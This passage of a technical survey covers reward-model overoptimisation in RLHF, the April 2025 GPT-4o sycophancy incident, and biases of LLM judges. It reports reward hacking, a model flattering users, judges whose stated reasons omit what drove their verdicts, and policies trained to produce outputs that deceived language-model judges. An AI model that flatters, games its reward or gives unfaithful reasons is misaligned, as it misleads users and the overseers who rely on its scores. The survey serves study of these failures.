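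If the noise has half the variance of the gold reward, answers that score 3 have an average gold reward of 2, and answers that score 6 have an average of 4. More optimisation therefore always helps a little under this kind of error. Quality can fall as the score rises only if the relation between them changes as training changes the policy. For example, longer answers may be better throughout the training data, while answers far longer than any in the data are worse.

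### The first measurements

Overoptimisation means raising the proxy reward so far that the gold reward stops rising or starts to fall. Measuring it with human raters would take many judgements, because people would have to assess the policy at every stage of training. Gao and colleagues therefore used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model to supply the gold reward. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they kept a tenth of these for testing. They trained smaller proxy reward models on the labels, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, and optimised a policy against each one. The gold reward first rose and then fell, while the proxy reward kept rising.

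One of the prompts is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With a 12-million-parameter proxy, the best of ten answers was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was a sentence about tornadoes, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. The best of 30,000 was about potholes, and the gold score rose to 0.55. Scores on single prompts are this erratic, but the average over many prompts follows a smooth curve.

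Gao and colleagues describe the curves in terms of $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, the square root of the policy's KL divergence from the starting model. For best-of-n selection, the gold reward is

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{bon}} - \beta_{\text{bon}}\, d)$$

and for reinforcement learning it is

$$R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{RL}} - \beta_{\text{RL}} \log d)$$

The starting policy has a gold reward of zero. The coefficient $\alpha$ sets the early gain, and $\beta_{\text{bon}}$ or $\beta_{\text{RL}}$ sets how quickly the gain runs out. These coefficients are fitted and are unrelated to the weight of the KL penalty, which is also written $\beta$.

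The best-of-n curve peaks at $d = \alpha_{\text{bon}}/2\beta_{\text{bon}}$, where the gold reward is $\alpha_{\text{bon}}^2/4\beta_{\text{bon}}$. For best-of-n selection, the KL divergence depends only on the number of answers drawn:

$$\mathrm{KL} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

With made-up coefficients of $\alpha_{\text{bon}} = 1$ and $\beta_{\text{bon}} = 0.2$, the formulas give these values:

| Answers drawn | KL | $d$ | Gold reward |
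|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.99 |
| 1,400 | 6.2 | 2.5 | 1.25 (peak) |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.2 | 1.16 |

In this example, sixteen answers give about four-fifths of the maximum gain. Drawing answers past the peak does little damage, because the KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of $n$. The gold reward would not fall back to zero until a developer drew about 200 billion answers.

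The reinforcement-learning curve peaks where $\log d = \alpha_{\text{RL}}/\beta_{\text{RL}} - 1$, at a gold reward of $\beta_{\text{RL}}\, d$. If $\alpha_{\text{RL}}$ is 1 and $\beta_{\text{RL}}$ is 0.4, the peak comes at a KL divergence of 20, with a gold reward of 1.8. Lowering $\beta_{\text{RL}}$ to 0.35 moves the peak to a KL divergence of 41 and raises the gold reward there to 2.2. The safe distance is very sensitive to how robust the reward model is, so a developer can't reuse a limit that worked with a different reward model.

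Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data with up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it correctly predicted the results with up to 60,000. Their reinforcement-learning formula can't be right very close to the starting point, where its slope is infinite. They tried alternatives without that flaw, but these fit worse or needed an extra coefficient.

### What moves the peak

Larger proxy reward models were more robust. In the reinforcement-learning runs, $\alpha_{\text{RL}}$ was about the same across proxy sizes, while $\beta_{\text{RL}}$ shrank steadily as the proxy grew. Gao and colleagues attribute most of $\beta_{\text{RL}}$ to failures on unfamiliar answers.

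More data helped too, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were hardly better than guessing, which gives a loss of 0.693. Training on 2,000 comparisons lowered the loss to 0.686, and four passes through the same comparisons lowered it only to 0.684. One pass through 8,000 comparisons lowered it to 0.655.

A 6-billion-parameter policy started with a higher gold reward than a 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from training, but gold reward peaked at nearly the same KL divergence for both, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold reward. Gao and colleagues compared only these two sizes, and they warn that the trends may not hold for policies that can deliberately manipulate the reward model.

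Policies that had moved equally far from the starting model had about the same gold reward with or without the KL penalty, so the penalty worked much like stopping training early. It did raise the proxy reward at a given distance, which widened the gap between proxy and gold reward. These results may partly explain why NVIDIA's team could do without the penalty, though Gao and colleagues caution that the results could depend on their training settings.

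KL divergence is a poor way to compare different optimization methods. Reinforcement learning increased it much more than best-of-n selection did for the same gain in reward, because many changes to a policy's wording affect neither the proxy reward nor the gold reward. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy reward instead, the two methods looked more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold reward.

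They also calculated the effect of pausing at regular intervals to collect new comparisons and retrain the reward model. Splitting a distance $d$ into $k$ equal stages would add $\beta_{\text{RL}}\, d \log k$ to the final gold reward. In the example with a peak of 1.8, one retraining halfway would add 1.2. This assumes that every new reward model is as robust as the first and that the distances add up. The survey by Wang and colleagues cites later experiments in which retraining slowed overoptimization, but each round helped less than the one before.

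All these experiments leave out errors in the raters' own judgement, because the gold reward was itself a reward model trained on raters' choices.

Training without a separate reward model doesn't prevent overoptimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) applied the reinforcement-learning formula to methods such as direct preference optimisation, using GPT-4's verdicts as the gold standard. The formula fitted well, with half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. But a quadratic curve in $d$ fitted about as well, so the results don't show that the formula's logarithm is needed.

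NVIDIA's training runs suggest that larger reward models also help outside the laboratory setting. Wang and colleagues trained the same kind of policy against reward models of different sizes. With a 7-billion-parameter reward model, the score rose largely because the answers got longer, and the Arena-Hard result depended heavily on whether the test corrected for style. With the 72-billion-parameter model, answer length was much more stable. That policy also did about 3 per cent better on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, while results on code differed by less than 1 per cent.

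### Which habits the policy picks up

The curves show how much quality is lost but not what the policy does instead. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, predict this from a sample of the policy's answers. Early in training, the average amount of a feature $f$, such as the number of headings, changes by about

$$\Delta\,\mathbb{E}[f] \approx \eta\,\mathrm{Cov}(f, r)$$

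where $\eta$ grows with the learning rate and the number of steps. The covariance measures how far the feature and the score rise together among answers to the same prompt. Suppose half the answers to a prompt contain a list, and they score 1 point higher on average than the others. The covariance is 0.25, and with $\eta$ at 0.1 the share of answers with lists rises from 50 to 52.5 per cent.

A feature can therefore become more common even if it doesn't itself raise the reward model's score, as long as it tends to appear with something that does. A feature that never appears in the policy's answers has zero covariance with the score, so training can't reinforce it until the policy happens to produce it.

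The researchers tested this on six policies that had already trained for 600 steps against a small reward model, itself trained on 3,000 preference pairs. The policies' answers averaged about 16 headings or bold phrases and about 15 list markers, and 39 per cent ended with a summary. The proxy reward was about 0.7 standard deviations above the gold reward, which came from two Skywork models.

They then made eight altered copies of the reward model that valued such features more or less, and continued training each policy against each copy. In two of the eight cases, the answers grew so long that 48 and 30 per cent of them reached the length limit, and the researchers left those cases out of the main analysis. For the other six, the forecasts made before training accounted for 82 per cent of the change in features after 200 steps. The forecast direction was correct for all 20 changes on which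 the forecasts for the six policies agreed.

The experiments also show that the KL penalty controls training less than the formula for the best policy implies. The penalty's weight, $\beta$, did not affect how fast the features changed at first. The changes then levelled off at about half the size that the formula predicts, as if training included an extra penalty. Halving $\beta$ should therefore move the policy less than twice as far.

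### How much more data buys

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the gold reward depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive one. If a developer has $M$ comparisons and lets the policy move a KL divergence of at most $K$, the gain in gold reward grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}$$

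A simpler problem is picking the best of several random draws. If answer quality is normally distributed, the best of 10 answers is on average 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 100 is 2.5 above, and the best of 1,000 is 3.2 above. For large $N$, the best of $N$ is about $\sqrt{2 \log N}$ standard deviations above the mean.

Both limits in the formula come from this. A policy that can move only $K$ from its starting point can do about as well as picking the best of $e^K$ answers, which gives a gain of $\sqrt{2K}$. And $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different answers. The data contain no information about any others, so the gain can't exceed that of picking the best of those $2M$. In full, the upper limit is

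$$\text{gain} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\; \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the spread of gold rewards and $p$ is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Aouad and colleagues prove that a well-chosen set of comparisons can come within a constant factor of this limit, even when the labels contain Bradley-Terry noise.

The returns on data therefore shrink quickly. The square root of $\log M$ is 2.63 for 1,000 comparisons, 3.03 for 10,000, 3.39 for 100,000 and 3.72 for a million. Going from 100,000 to a million takes a hundred times as many new labels as going from 1,000 to 10,000, but raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by less. A developer with 1,000 comparisons would need a trillion to double it.

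The formula also suggests letting the policy move until $K$ is close to $\log(pM)$. A smaller $K$ leaves some of the information in the data unused, and a larger one has the policy optimising against guesses. Ten times as much data justifies raising the KL limit by only 2.3, or drawing ten times as many answers in best-of-n selection.

To test the law, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter NVIDIA reward model as the gold standard and trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of its comparisons. They then measured the highest gold reward each proxy could reach on 128 new prompts when choosing from up to 8,192 answers. The table shows how much of the variation in that peak each formula explained for the smallest proxy.

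| Peak gold reward grows with | Share of variation explained |
|---|---|
| $\sqrt{\log M}$ | 99.2% |
| $\log M$ | 99.0% |
| $\sqrt{M}$ | 80.3% |
| $M$ | 57.1% |

The experiment clearly rules out growth in proportion to $M$ or $\sqrt{M}$, but it is less decisive between $\log M$ and $\sqrt{\log M}$. With noisy labels, $\log M$ fitted the smallest proxy slightly better, while $\sqrt{\log M}$ fitted the two larger ones better. With either formula, each doubling of the data adds roughly the same modest amount over the range tested.

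The theory doesn't explain why the gold reward falls after its peak. Its proof uses a proxy that makes the best possible estimate from the data, and optimising such a proxy too far stops raising the gold reward but doesn't lower it. But a trained reward model can be confidently wrong about unfamiliar answers. Aouad and colleagues also used no human labels and trained no policies in their experiments. To compare with reinforcement learning, they reweighted a fixed pool of answers according to the formula for the best policy.

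The law also does not cover improvements in the labels. One gold model labelled every pair, so $M$ measures only quantity. In the Skywork experiments, better labels helped more than additional uncurated pairs.

### ChatGPT's sycophantic update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. OpenAI changed the model's instructions late on Sunday to limit the effect, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

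OpenAI trains its chat models on a weighted mixture of reward signals for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an update to GPT‑4o added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI attributed the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback.

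A small change in the weights on the reward signals can make training push the policy towards flattery. Suppose an honest reply scores 1 point higher than a flattering one on the primary signal, and the flattering reply scores 3 points higher on user feedback. If feedback has a weight of 0.2 and the primary signal 0.8, the honest reply scores 0.2 higher overall. If the weights are 0.3 and 0.7, the flattering reply scores 0.2 higher. OpenAI has not published its actual weights.

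The checks before release missed the problem partly because one of them relied on the same user feedback that had helped cause it. People in a small trial seemed to like the new model, but OpenAI judged this partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it had also added to training. The model generally did well on OpenAI's other behaviour tests, but none of those required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the user trial, and later called this the wrong decision. It has since added tests for sycophancy and committed to blocking a release over behaviour problems even if user trials look good.

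The incident is good evidence that optimising for user approval can make answers worse for users, but weaker evidence about scalar reward models in particular. In its account, OpenAI doesn't say what kind of model produced the primary signal, and it calls its explanation an early assessment. The update combined several changes, and OpenAI published no experiment that separated their effects.

### Rufus-Air

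When Chang and colleagues recently trained Amazon's Rufus-Air, they expected overoptimization and tried to limit it, partly by putting RLHF last. They had noticed that answers grew longer during the earlier stages of training without becoming correspondingly more useful. In this final stage, they used Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B to score answers, aiming to make them concise, helpful and harmless.

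The model was trained on the raw score with a length penalty. The penalty reduced positive scores for answers that were too long but left negative scores unchanged, probably because shrinking a negative score toward zero would raise it. But a Bradley-Terry score has no natural zero, so whether the penalty applies to a long answer depends partly on an arbitrary offset.

The policy wrote five answers to each prompt, in batches of 768 prompts. Chang and colleagues released the version from iteration 29. If each iteration used one batch, the released version had trained on about 22,000 prompts, less than a third of the set. The table compares it with the version from just before this stage.

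| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard v2, hard prompts | 83.1 | 89.1 |
| Arena-Hard v2, creative writing | 38.6 | 53.0 |
| IFBench (instruction-following) | 80.0 | 80.7 |
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 85.0 | 83.8 |
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 90.0 | 90.0 |
| BrowseComp (web research) | 37.2 | 37.1 |
| Seal-0 (questions with conflicting search results) | 54.0 | 51.4 |

The stage greatly improved open-ended answers and barely changed most other skills. The AIME 2024 score fell by less than the value of one of the test's 30 problems. The Seal-0 score fell by more, but Chang and colleagues did not track it during this stage, and one pair of results is not enough to show that the reward model caused the drop.

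Chang and colleagues don't explain why they stopped at iteration 29. During training they tracked the reward, the average answer length and, every five steps, the score on Arena-Hard prompts that the policy had not trained on. The same Skywork model gave those scores, so they could show whether the gains carried over to new prompts, but not whether the answers were really better. The Arena-Hard results in the table are more independent because a different judge, Claude Sonnet 4, compared the policy's answers with those of an early version of GPT-4.

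## Is a judge that writes its verdict more reliable?

The Arena-Hard verdicts on Rufus-Air came from a generative judge, and some developers now also use such judges during training. Judges that reason before they decide tend to be more accurate on difficult questions. But they have biases of their own, and their extra accuracy hasn't reliably produced better policies.

### Prompts, comparisons and grades

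A judge's prompt contains the user's question, one or two answers, the criteria and the format for the verdict. In pairwise judging, the model reads two answers and picks the better one. In single grading, it reads one answer and gives it a score, such as a whole number from 0 to 9. A developer can change the criteria by rewriting the prompt, whereas a scalar reward model would need new preference data.

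Zheng and colleagues established the method in 2023 with MT-Bench, a test of conversation that used GPT-4 as a judge. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-4 agreed with people 80 to 85 per cent of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another (81 to 82 per cent).

The first judges were general chat models. Developers have since trained models specifically to judge, often by reinforcement learning. The judge writes its reasoning and then a verdict, and it receives a reward if the verdict matches the label on the preference pair, so nobody has to label the reasoning. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) reports that this training raised a 4-billion-parameter judge's accuracy on pairs of stories from 60.0 to 83.2 per cent. Training it to imitate a larger model's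 reasoning raised accuracy only to 64.7 per cent.

### From a verdict to a reward

Reinforcement learning usually needs a number for every answer, so the developer has to convert the verdicts. With single grading, the grade itself can be the reward, but whole-number grades produce many ties. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, instead average the possible grades, weighting each one by the probability that the judge assigns to it:

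$$r = \sum_{k=0}^{9} k\, p(k)$$

If the judge gives grade 6 a probability of 0.1, grade 7 a probability of 0.5 and grade 8 a probability of 0.4, the reward is 7.3.

Pairwise verdicts need something to compare each answer with. One method takes the policy's own most predictable answer as a reference and uses the probability of the verdict token that favours the new answer:

$$r(x,y) = P(\text{verdict} = y \mid x,\, y,\, y_{\text{ref}})$$

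Using the probability of the verdict token as the reward works poorly when the judge reasons first. Once the judge has written that answer A is better because it explains how to test the soil, the next token is almost certain to be "A". The reward is then close to 1 whether A is slightly better or much better.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RRC*, ignore these probabilities and count wins. The policy writes several answers to a prompt, the judge compares them, and each answer's reward is proportional to the number of others it beats:

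$$r(x,y_i) = \alpha \sum_{j \ne i} \mathbf{1}[\,y_i \text{ beats } y_j\,]$$

With four basil answers and a consistent judge, the best answer wins three comparisons and the worst wins none. The rewards are evenly spaced no matter how close the answers are in quality, so this method also loses how much better one answer is than another.

A judge's verdicts can also form a cycle, with A beating B, B beating C, and C beating A. This can't happen when each response has a fixed score. Wang, Zhu and colleagues ask for several verdicts on each pair, take the majority, and drop the least-supported preferences until no cycle remains.

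Comparing every pair also takes a lot of computation. The paper's second method compares each new answer only with a fixed set of answers from an earlier version of the policy. With 16 new answers and four fixed ones, this takes 64 comparisons instead of 120. The saving disappears once there are about half as many fixed answers as new ones.

### Verdicts that depend on the order

Unlike a scalar reward model, a pairwise judge can favour whichever answer comes first. The usual test is to swap the two answers and see whether the same one still wins.

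*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, a July audit by Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), ran this test on LLMBar, a set of 419 deliberately difficult pairs. Swapping the order of the answers changed 32 per cent of verdicts from Qwen3-1.7B, the smallest judge, and between 11.7 and 14.7 per cent of verdicts from four versions of the much more capable MiniMax M2. More accurate judges generally changed their verdicts less often (a correlation of −0.96 across eight judges). The measured bias from meaningless padding was 54.7 per cent for the smallest judge and about 13 per cent for the MiniMax models.

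A larger judge isn't always more accurate. Between the 1.7-billion and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3, accuracy rose from 46.3 to 67.8 per cent on LLMBar but fell from 77.9 to 76.9 per cent on PandaLM, a broader set of comparisons.

Order effects can be much larger. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, collected 9,312 verdicts from older open models in the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi families. Swapping the answers reversed 55.4 per cent of the verdicts, and 78.8 per cent of those from the Gemma judges. Random mistakes can't explain rates this high. If a judge ignored the order and picked answer A with probability $p$ each time, its two verdicts would differ with probability

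$$2p(1-p) \le \tfrac{1}{2}$$

Developers can have the judge compare each pair in both orders and treat a reversal as a tie. This cancels the order effect on average, but it doubles the number of comparisons. It also discards every pair with a reversal, so a judge that reverses more than half its verdicts provides little training signal.

### Reasons that leave out the cause

Written reasons would make a judge easier to check if they described what determined the verdict. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) had six judges compare pairs of answers. Each answer was followed by a false label, such as a date of 1950 or 2025. The study then swapped the labels and left the answers unchanged.

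On factual questions, moving the newer date from one answer to the other shifted GPT-4o's choices by 30 percentage points, yet its reasons never mentioned the dates. On creative writing, the same swap shifted Claude 3 Haiku's choices by 71 points, and its reasons never mentioned the dates either. Two of the six judges often cited the date on factual questions, in 46 and 57 per cent of their reasons, but the date influenced their verdicts too.

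The test used 100 pairs from each dataset and models that are now old, so current judges may behave differently. It still shows that a sensible explanation is weak evidence that the judge reached its verdict for sensible reasons. To find out whether a feature affects a judge, a developer has to run the same kind of controlled test as for a scalar reward model.

### Favour for its own answers

Judges often choose their own answers over another model's, which may be bias or may be because their answers are better. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical questions, Claude Opus ranked its own answers above 99.4 per cent of the competing ones, but outside judges also put Opus first. Measured against the outside rankings, all eight judges still placed their own answers too high, and how much they did so was not related to the quality of their answers.

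The same difficulty arises when a judge scores answers from models in its own family. A simple measure of bias is the average score a judge gives its own family's answers minus the average it gives other families' answers. In the data from Awuni and colleagues, this measure had a correlation of 0.95 with answer quality across the four families, so a large gap may reflect better answers rather than bias. Qwen judges gave Qwen answers an average of 0.620 out of 1 and the other families' answers 0.460, but Qwen also wrote the strongest answers. Yi judges gave Yi answers, which were the weakest, 0.497 and the others 0.501.

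A better comparison keeps the answers the same and changes the judge:

| Family of the answers | Support from same-family judge | Average support from other judges |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.542 | 0.509 |
| Qwen | 0.620 | 0.544 |
| Gemma | 0.543 | 0.459 |
| Yi | 0.497 | 0.421 |

Every family now shows some favouritism, between 3.4 and 8.4 percentage points, and Yi shows as much as Qwen.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, found another problem with earlier measurements, which often counted how many times a judge chose its own answer when that answer was wrong. A judge that couldn't answer a question may also be unable to recognise the right answer, and would then choose a wrong one quite often, whichever model wrote it. Roytburg and colleagues therefore replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question.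 They count the judge's support for its own answer as bias only if it is higher than its support for the replacement.

This control accounted for an average of 89.6 per cent of the self-preference in four earlier studies. On the open-ended questions of AlpacaEval, for example, an 8-billion-parameter Llama judge gave 39.1 per cent support to its own inferior answers, only 6.8 points more than it gave to other models' inferior answers. The remaining bias was larger in more capable judges from the Qwen2.5 family. It was about zero at 3 billion parameters and below, 4.9 points at 7 billion and 11.9 points at 32 billion.

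Yang, Hu and colleagues tried to remove differences in quality from the comparison. Two language models graded answers from 20 others, and each of the 20 then judged pairs in which its own answer and a rival's had nearly equal grades. The researchers measured how often each model chose its own answer in both orders and subtracted the rate at which it chose one third-party answer over another. The result ranged from +0.31 for LongCat-Flash-Chat to −0.23 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Eight models clearly favoured their own answers and nine favoured other models'. The method assumes that answers with equal grades are equally good, but the two grading models could be wrong.

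Familiar wording is a likely cause of much of the bias. In the Awuni study, text from a judge's own family was about twice as predictable to that judge, per token, as text from other families. Adjusting for this difference reduced the estimated effect of family by 61 per cent. Familiarity may not explain all of the bias, because *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) still found self-preference when judges compared their own answers with equally predictable ones. The preference was clear on programming questions and very slight on medical ones.

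A judge can also favour an answer merely because the prompt labels it as the judge's own. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had ten models choose story elements from a fixed list, so that the choices carried no writing style. Without labels, the judges showed no preference for their own choices after the researchers controlled for quality and excluded two judges that gave mostly two neighbouring scores. But all ten scored choices labelled "your own selection" higher than those labelled as another model's, by an average of about 0.4 points on a seven-point scale, whether or not the label was true.

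These biases are most serious when a judge compares different models, as on a leaderboard. During reinforcement learning, all the answers to a prompt usually come from the same policy, so a bias that favours them all equally would cancel out. A preference for predictable wording would still affect training, because some of the policy's answers are more predictable than others.

### Why a panel of judges adds little

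If judges made independent mistakes, a majority vote would correct most of them. The benefit shrinks when they go wrong on the same pairs. For $n$ judges whose errors have an average correlation of $\rho$, the panel carries about as much evidence as this many independent judges:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured a correlation of 0.21 in a panel of five open models, each with two prompts, so the panel's ten votes were worth about 3.5 independent ones. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found a correlation of 0.39 among nine models from seven families, which makes that panel worth 2.2 independent votes. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only $1/0.39$, or about 2.6.

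Kohli's nine judges decided whether one sentence follows from another, and the majority opinion of 100 people counted as the correct answer. On one dataset the panel was right 72.0 per cent of the time, compared with 67.5 per cent for the average judge and 71.8 per cent for the best. On another it was right 77.7 per cent of the time, well below the best judge's 84.2 per cent. A developer doesn't always know in advance which judge is best, so a panel can still be safer than picking one at random. Even when all nine judges agreed, they were wrong about 9 per cent of the time.

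More accurate judges also make correlated errors. Hossain and colleagues also tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which averaged 92 per cent accuracy on RewardBench 2 pairs. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three votes were equivalent to about 1.4 independent votes, and the majority was right 93.3 per cent of the time. Some of this correlation may come from mistakes in the benchmark, since accurate judges would all disagree with the same wrong label. Adding weaker models made the errors more independent, but an 11-judge panel of stronger and weaker models scored only 91.5 per cent.

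Asking one judge repeatedly helps even less. In the July audit, Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy on LLMBar rose from 46.3 per cent with one vote to 48.2 per cent with five. The errors of its repeated votes were almost perfectly correlated.

### Better rankings, but not always better policies

Wang, Zhu and colleagues trained scalar reward models and reasoning judges on the same 40,500 preference labels from HelpSteer3, using the same Llama backbones. The judges were clearly better at ranking answers on RM-Bench and JudgeBench. However, the judges were also trained on the annotators' written reasons and the scalar models were not, so the difference in design may not explain the whole gap.

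The researchers then used each model to train the same 8-billion-parameter policy. The table shows the policy's win rate on AlpacaEval 2, where another language model is the judge.

| Source of the reward | 3B reward model or judge | 8B reward model or judge |
|---|---|---|
| None (policy before reinforcement learning) | 27.4 | 27.4 |
| Scalar reward model | 30.5 | 33.2 |
| Judge, probability of the verdict | 31.4 | 35.8 |
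| Judge, wins among the policy's answers | 36.4 | 38.7 |
| Judge, wins against fixed answers | 35.8 | 39.4 |
| Judge, wins against fixed answers, eight votes each | 37.5 | 41.3 |

When verdict probabilities supplied the reward, the judges were only 0.9 and 2.6 points ahead of the scalar models. On WildBench, a test made from real users' requests, the larger judge did slightly worse than the scalar model. Counting wins gave the judges a lead of more than five points on AlpacaEval 2. But a developer could also turn a scalar model's scores into wins, which the comparison doesn't include. Some of the gain may therefore come from using ranks, whatever kind of model supplies them.

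Raychev and colleagues compared judges that reason with judges that only name the winner, using creative writing as the task. The answer-only judges resemble scalar reward models in deciding without written reasoning, but neither kind has a scalar head, so the study doesn't test scalar reward models directly. The gold standard was a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 judge trained on Reddit votes for stories, which agreed with the votes on new pairs 79 per cent of the time. The researchers used its verdicts to train smaller Qwen3 judges, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, and then used those judges to train policies.

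At every size, the reasoning judges agreed with the gold standard more often than the answer-only judges did on fixed pairs of human-written stories, but the answer-only judges trained better policies in seven of eight settings. The policies' best ratings differed by an average of 126 Elo points, a gap at which the higher-rated policy wins about 67 per cent of the time. The difference was statistically clear in five settings. Policies trained with reasoning judges also fell further from their peak as training continued, by 130 points on average, compared with 60 for those trained with answer-only judges.

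A judge can become worse for training as its accuracy improves. An earlier version of one reasoning judge, which was 79.2 per cent accurate, trained a better policy than the later version, which was 82.3 per cent accurate.

It is unclear whether people would prefer the resulting stories. When a larger Qwen3 model compared the best stories from both kinds of training, those from training with answer-only judges won 42 of 80 comparisons, close to an even split. In one setting, 94 per cent of the stories from the highest-rated answer-only policy began with the same line. The answer-only judges learned by imitation and the others by reinforcement learning, so the reasoning itself may not explain the difference.

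Liu, Yu and colleagues got the opposite result with a broader range of prompts. Policies trained against judges that output only a grade learned to exploit those judges more and more, so the policies' gold scores eventually fell. Policies trained against reasoning judges reached very high gold scores, and a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge produced a better-scoring policy than a 14-billion-parameter judge without reasoning. But the high scores came from outputs that deceived language-model judges, including the one used in Arena-Hard. An 8-billion-parameter policy won about 90 per cent of that benchmark's creative-writing comparisons.

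The choice of gold standard may explain part of the conflict. The gold standard in the Raychev experiments was an answer-only judge, and answer-only judges trained the higher-rated policies. The other study used gpt-oss-120b, a model that reasons, and the successful judges had learned to imitate its reasoning. Each study may partly have measured how far a judge missed the same flaws as the gold standard. Raychev and colleagues raise this possibility about their own results but did not test it. The studies also used different training algorithms, which may explain some of the conflict too.

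### What the reasoning costs

Written reasoning takes far more time than a direct answer. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) timed an 8-billion-parameter judge that can work either way. The judge took 0.117 seconds to name the winner immediately and 27 seconds when it reasoned first, about 230 times as long. The fast method has no scalar head, but like a scalar model it needs only one forward pass, so its speed is a reasonable guide to a scalar model's.

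Servers can process many judgements at once, which hides some of this delay but still requires hardware. Liu, Yu and colleagues used 32 graphics processors to train each policy and another 32 to run the reasoning judge, for about 120 hours.

Judges are still much cheaper than people. Yang, Hu and colleagues paid $14.47 to grade 2,000 answers with Gemini 2.5 Pro and $63.34 to grade them with GPT-5. They estimated that three human annotators per answer would have cost $5,000 to $7,500. But reinforcement learning needs many more grades. At those prices, grading the two million texts in one of Ziegler and colleagues' early experiments would cost about $14,000 with Gemini and $63,000 with GPT-5.

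### Calling the slow judge only when needed

Many pairs are easy enough to judge without reasoning. A hybrid makes a quick judgement first and uses reasoning only when that judgement is uncertain. One recent system uses a scalar reward model for the quick judgement and sends uncertain pairs to DeepSeek-R1, a separate reasoning model. Wu, Zhang and colleagues put both steps in one model.

Their model, built on Qwen3, reads both answers and predicts a single token, A or B. It then calculates two measures of confidence. One is the gap between the probabilities of the two verdicts:

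$$C = |P(A) - P(B)|$$

If A has a probability of 0.55 and B has 0.40, the gap is 0.15. The other measure falls when the model gives noticeable probability to tokens that aren't verdicts. If both measures are below their thresholds, the software adds the word "tie" to the prompt, which makes the model reason before it gives a final verdict. The thresholds are the model's average confidence on training pairs that it judged correctly.

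The table compares the three ways of using the 8-billion-parameter version, along with a scalar reward model on the same backbone.

| Method | RewardBench | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always fast | 87.5 | 80.3 | 65.1 | 77.6 |
| Always slow | 91.9 | 88.2 | 72.4 | 84.2 |
| Hybrid | 92.0 | 87.9 | 73.0 | 84.3 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B (scalar) | 93.7 | 82.6 | 73.4 | 83.2 |

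The hybrid matched the slow judge with 22.5 per cent fewer tokens and in 27.1 per cent less time. The time saving was 44 per cent on RewardBench, where many pairs are easy, but only 9.5 per cent on JudgeBench. The scalar model scored about one point lower on average, entirely because of RM-Bench, but it was trained on millions of preference pairs, while the hybrid used about 20,000. Reasoning may therefore be most useful to a developer with little preference data.

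The model settled 39 per cent of pairs without reasoning and got 3.8 per cent of those wrong. Reasoning would have corrected fewer than a third of these mistakes, so the confidence test rarely made the model skip reasoning it needed. The test was less effective at identifying pairs where reasoning would do harm. On JudgeBench, reasoning corrected the fast verdict in 25.7 per cent of pairs and turned a correct verdict into a wrong one in 18.1 per cent. Always choosing the better of the two verdicts would have given 90.3 per cent accuracy instead of 73.0. Wu, Zhang and colleagues tested the hybrid only on fixed pairs, and the experiments with policies give little reason to expect its accuracy to carry over to training.

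## Can the biases be removed?

Researchers have tried to remove these biases by combining several reward models, changing how a reward model is trained, or correcting its scores after training. Most of these methods reduce the bias they target, at least on some tests. It is less clear whether they produce better policies, because reducing one bias can make another worse.

### Combining several reward models

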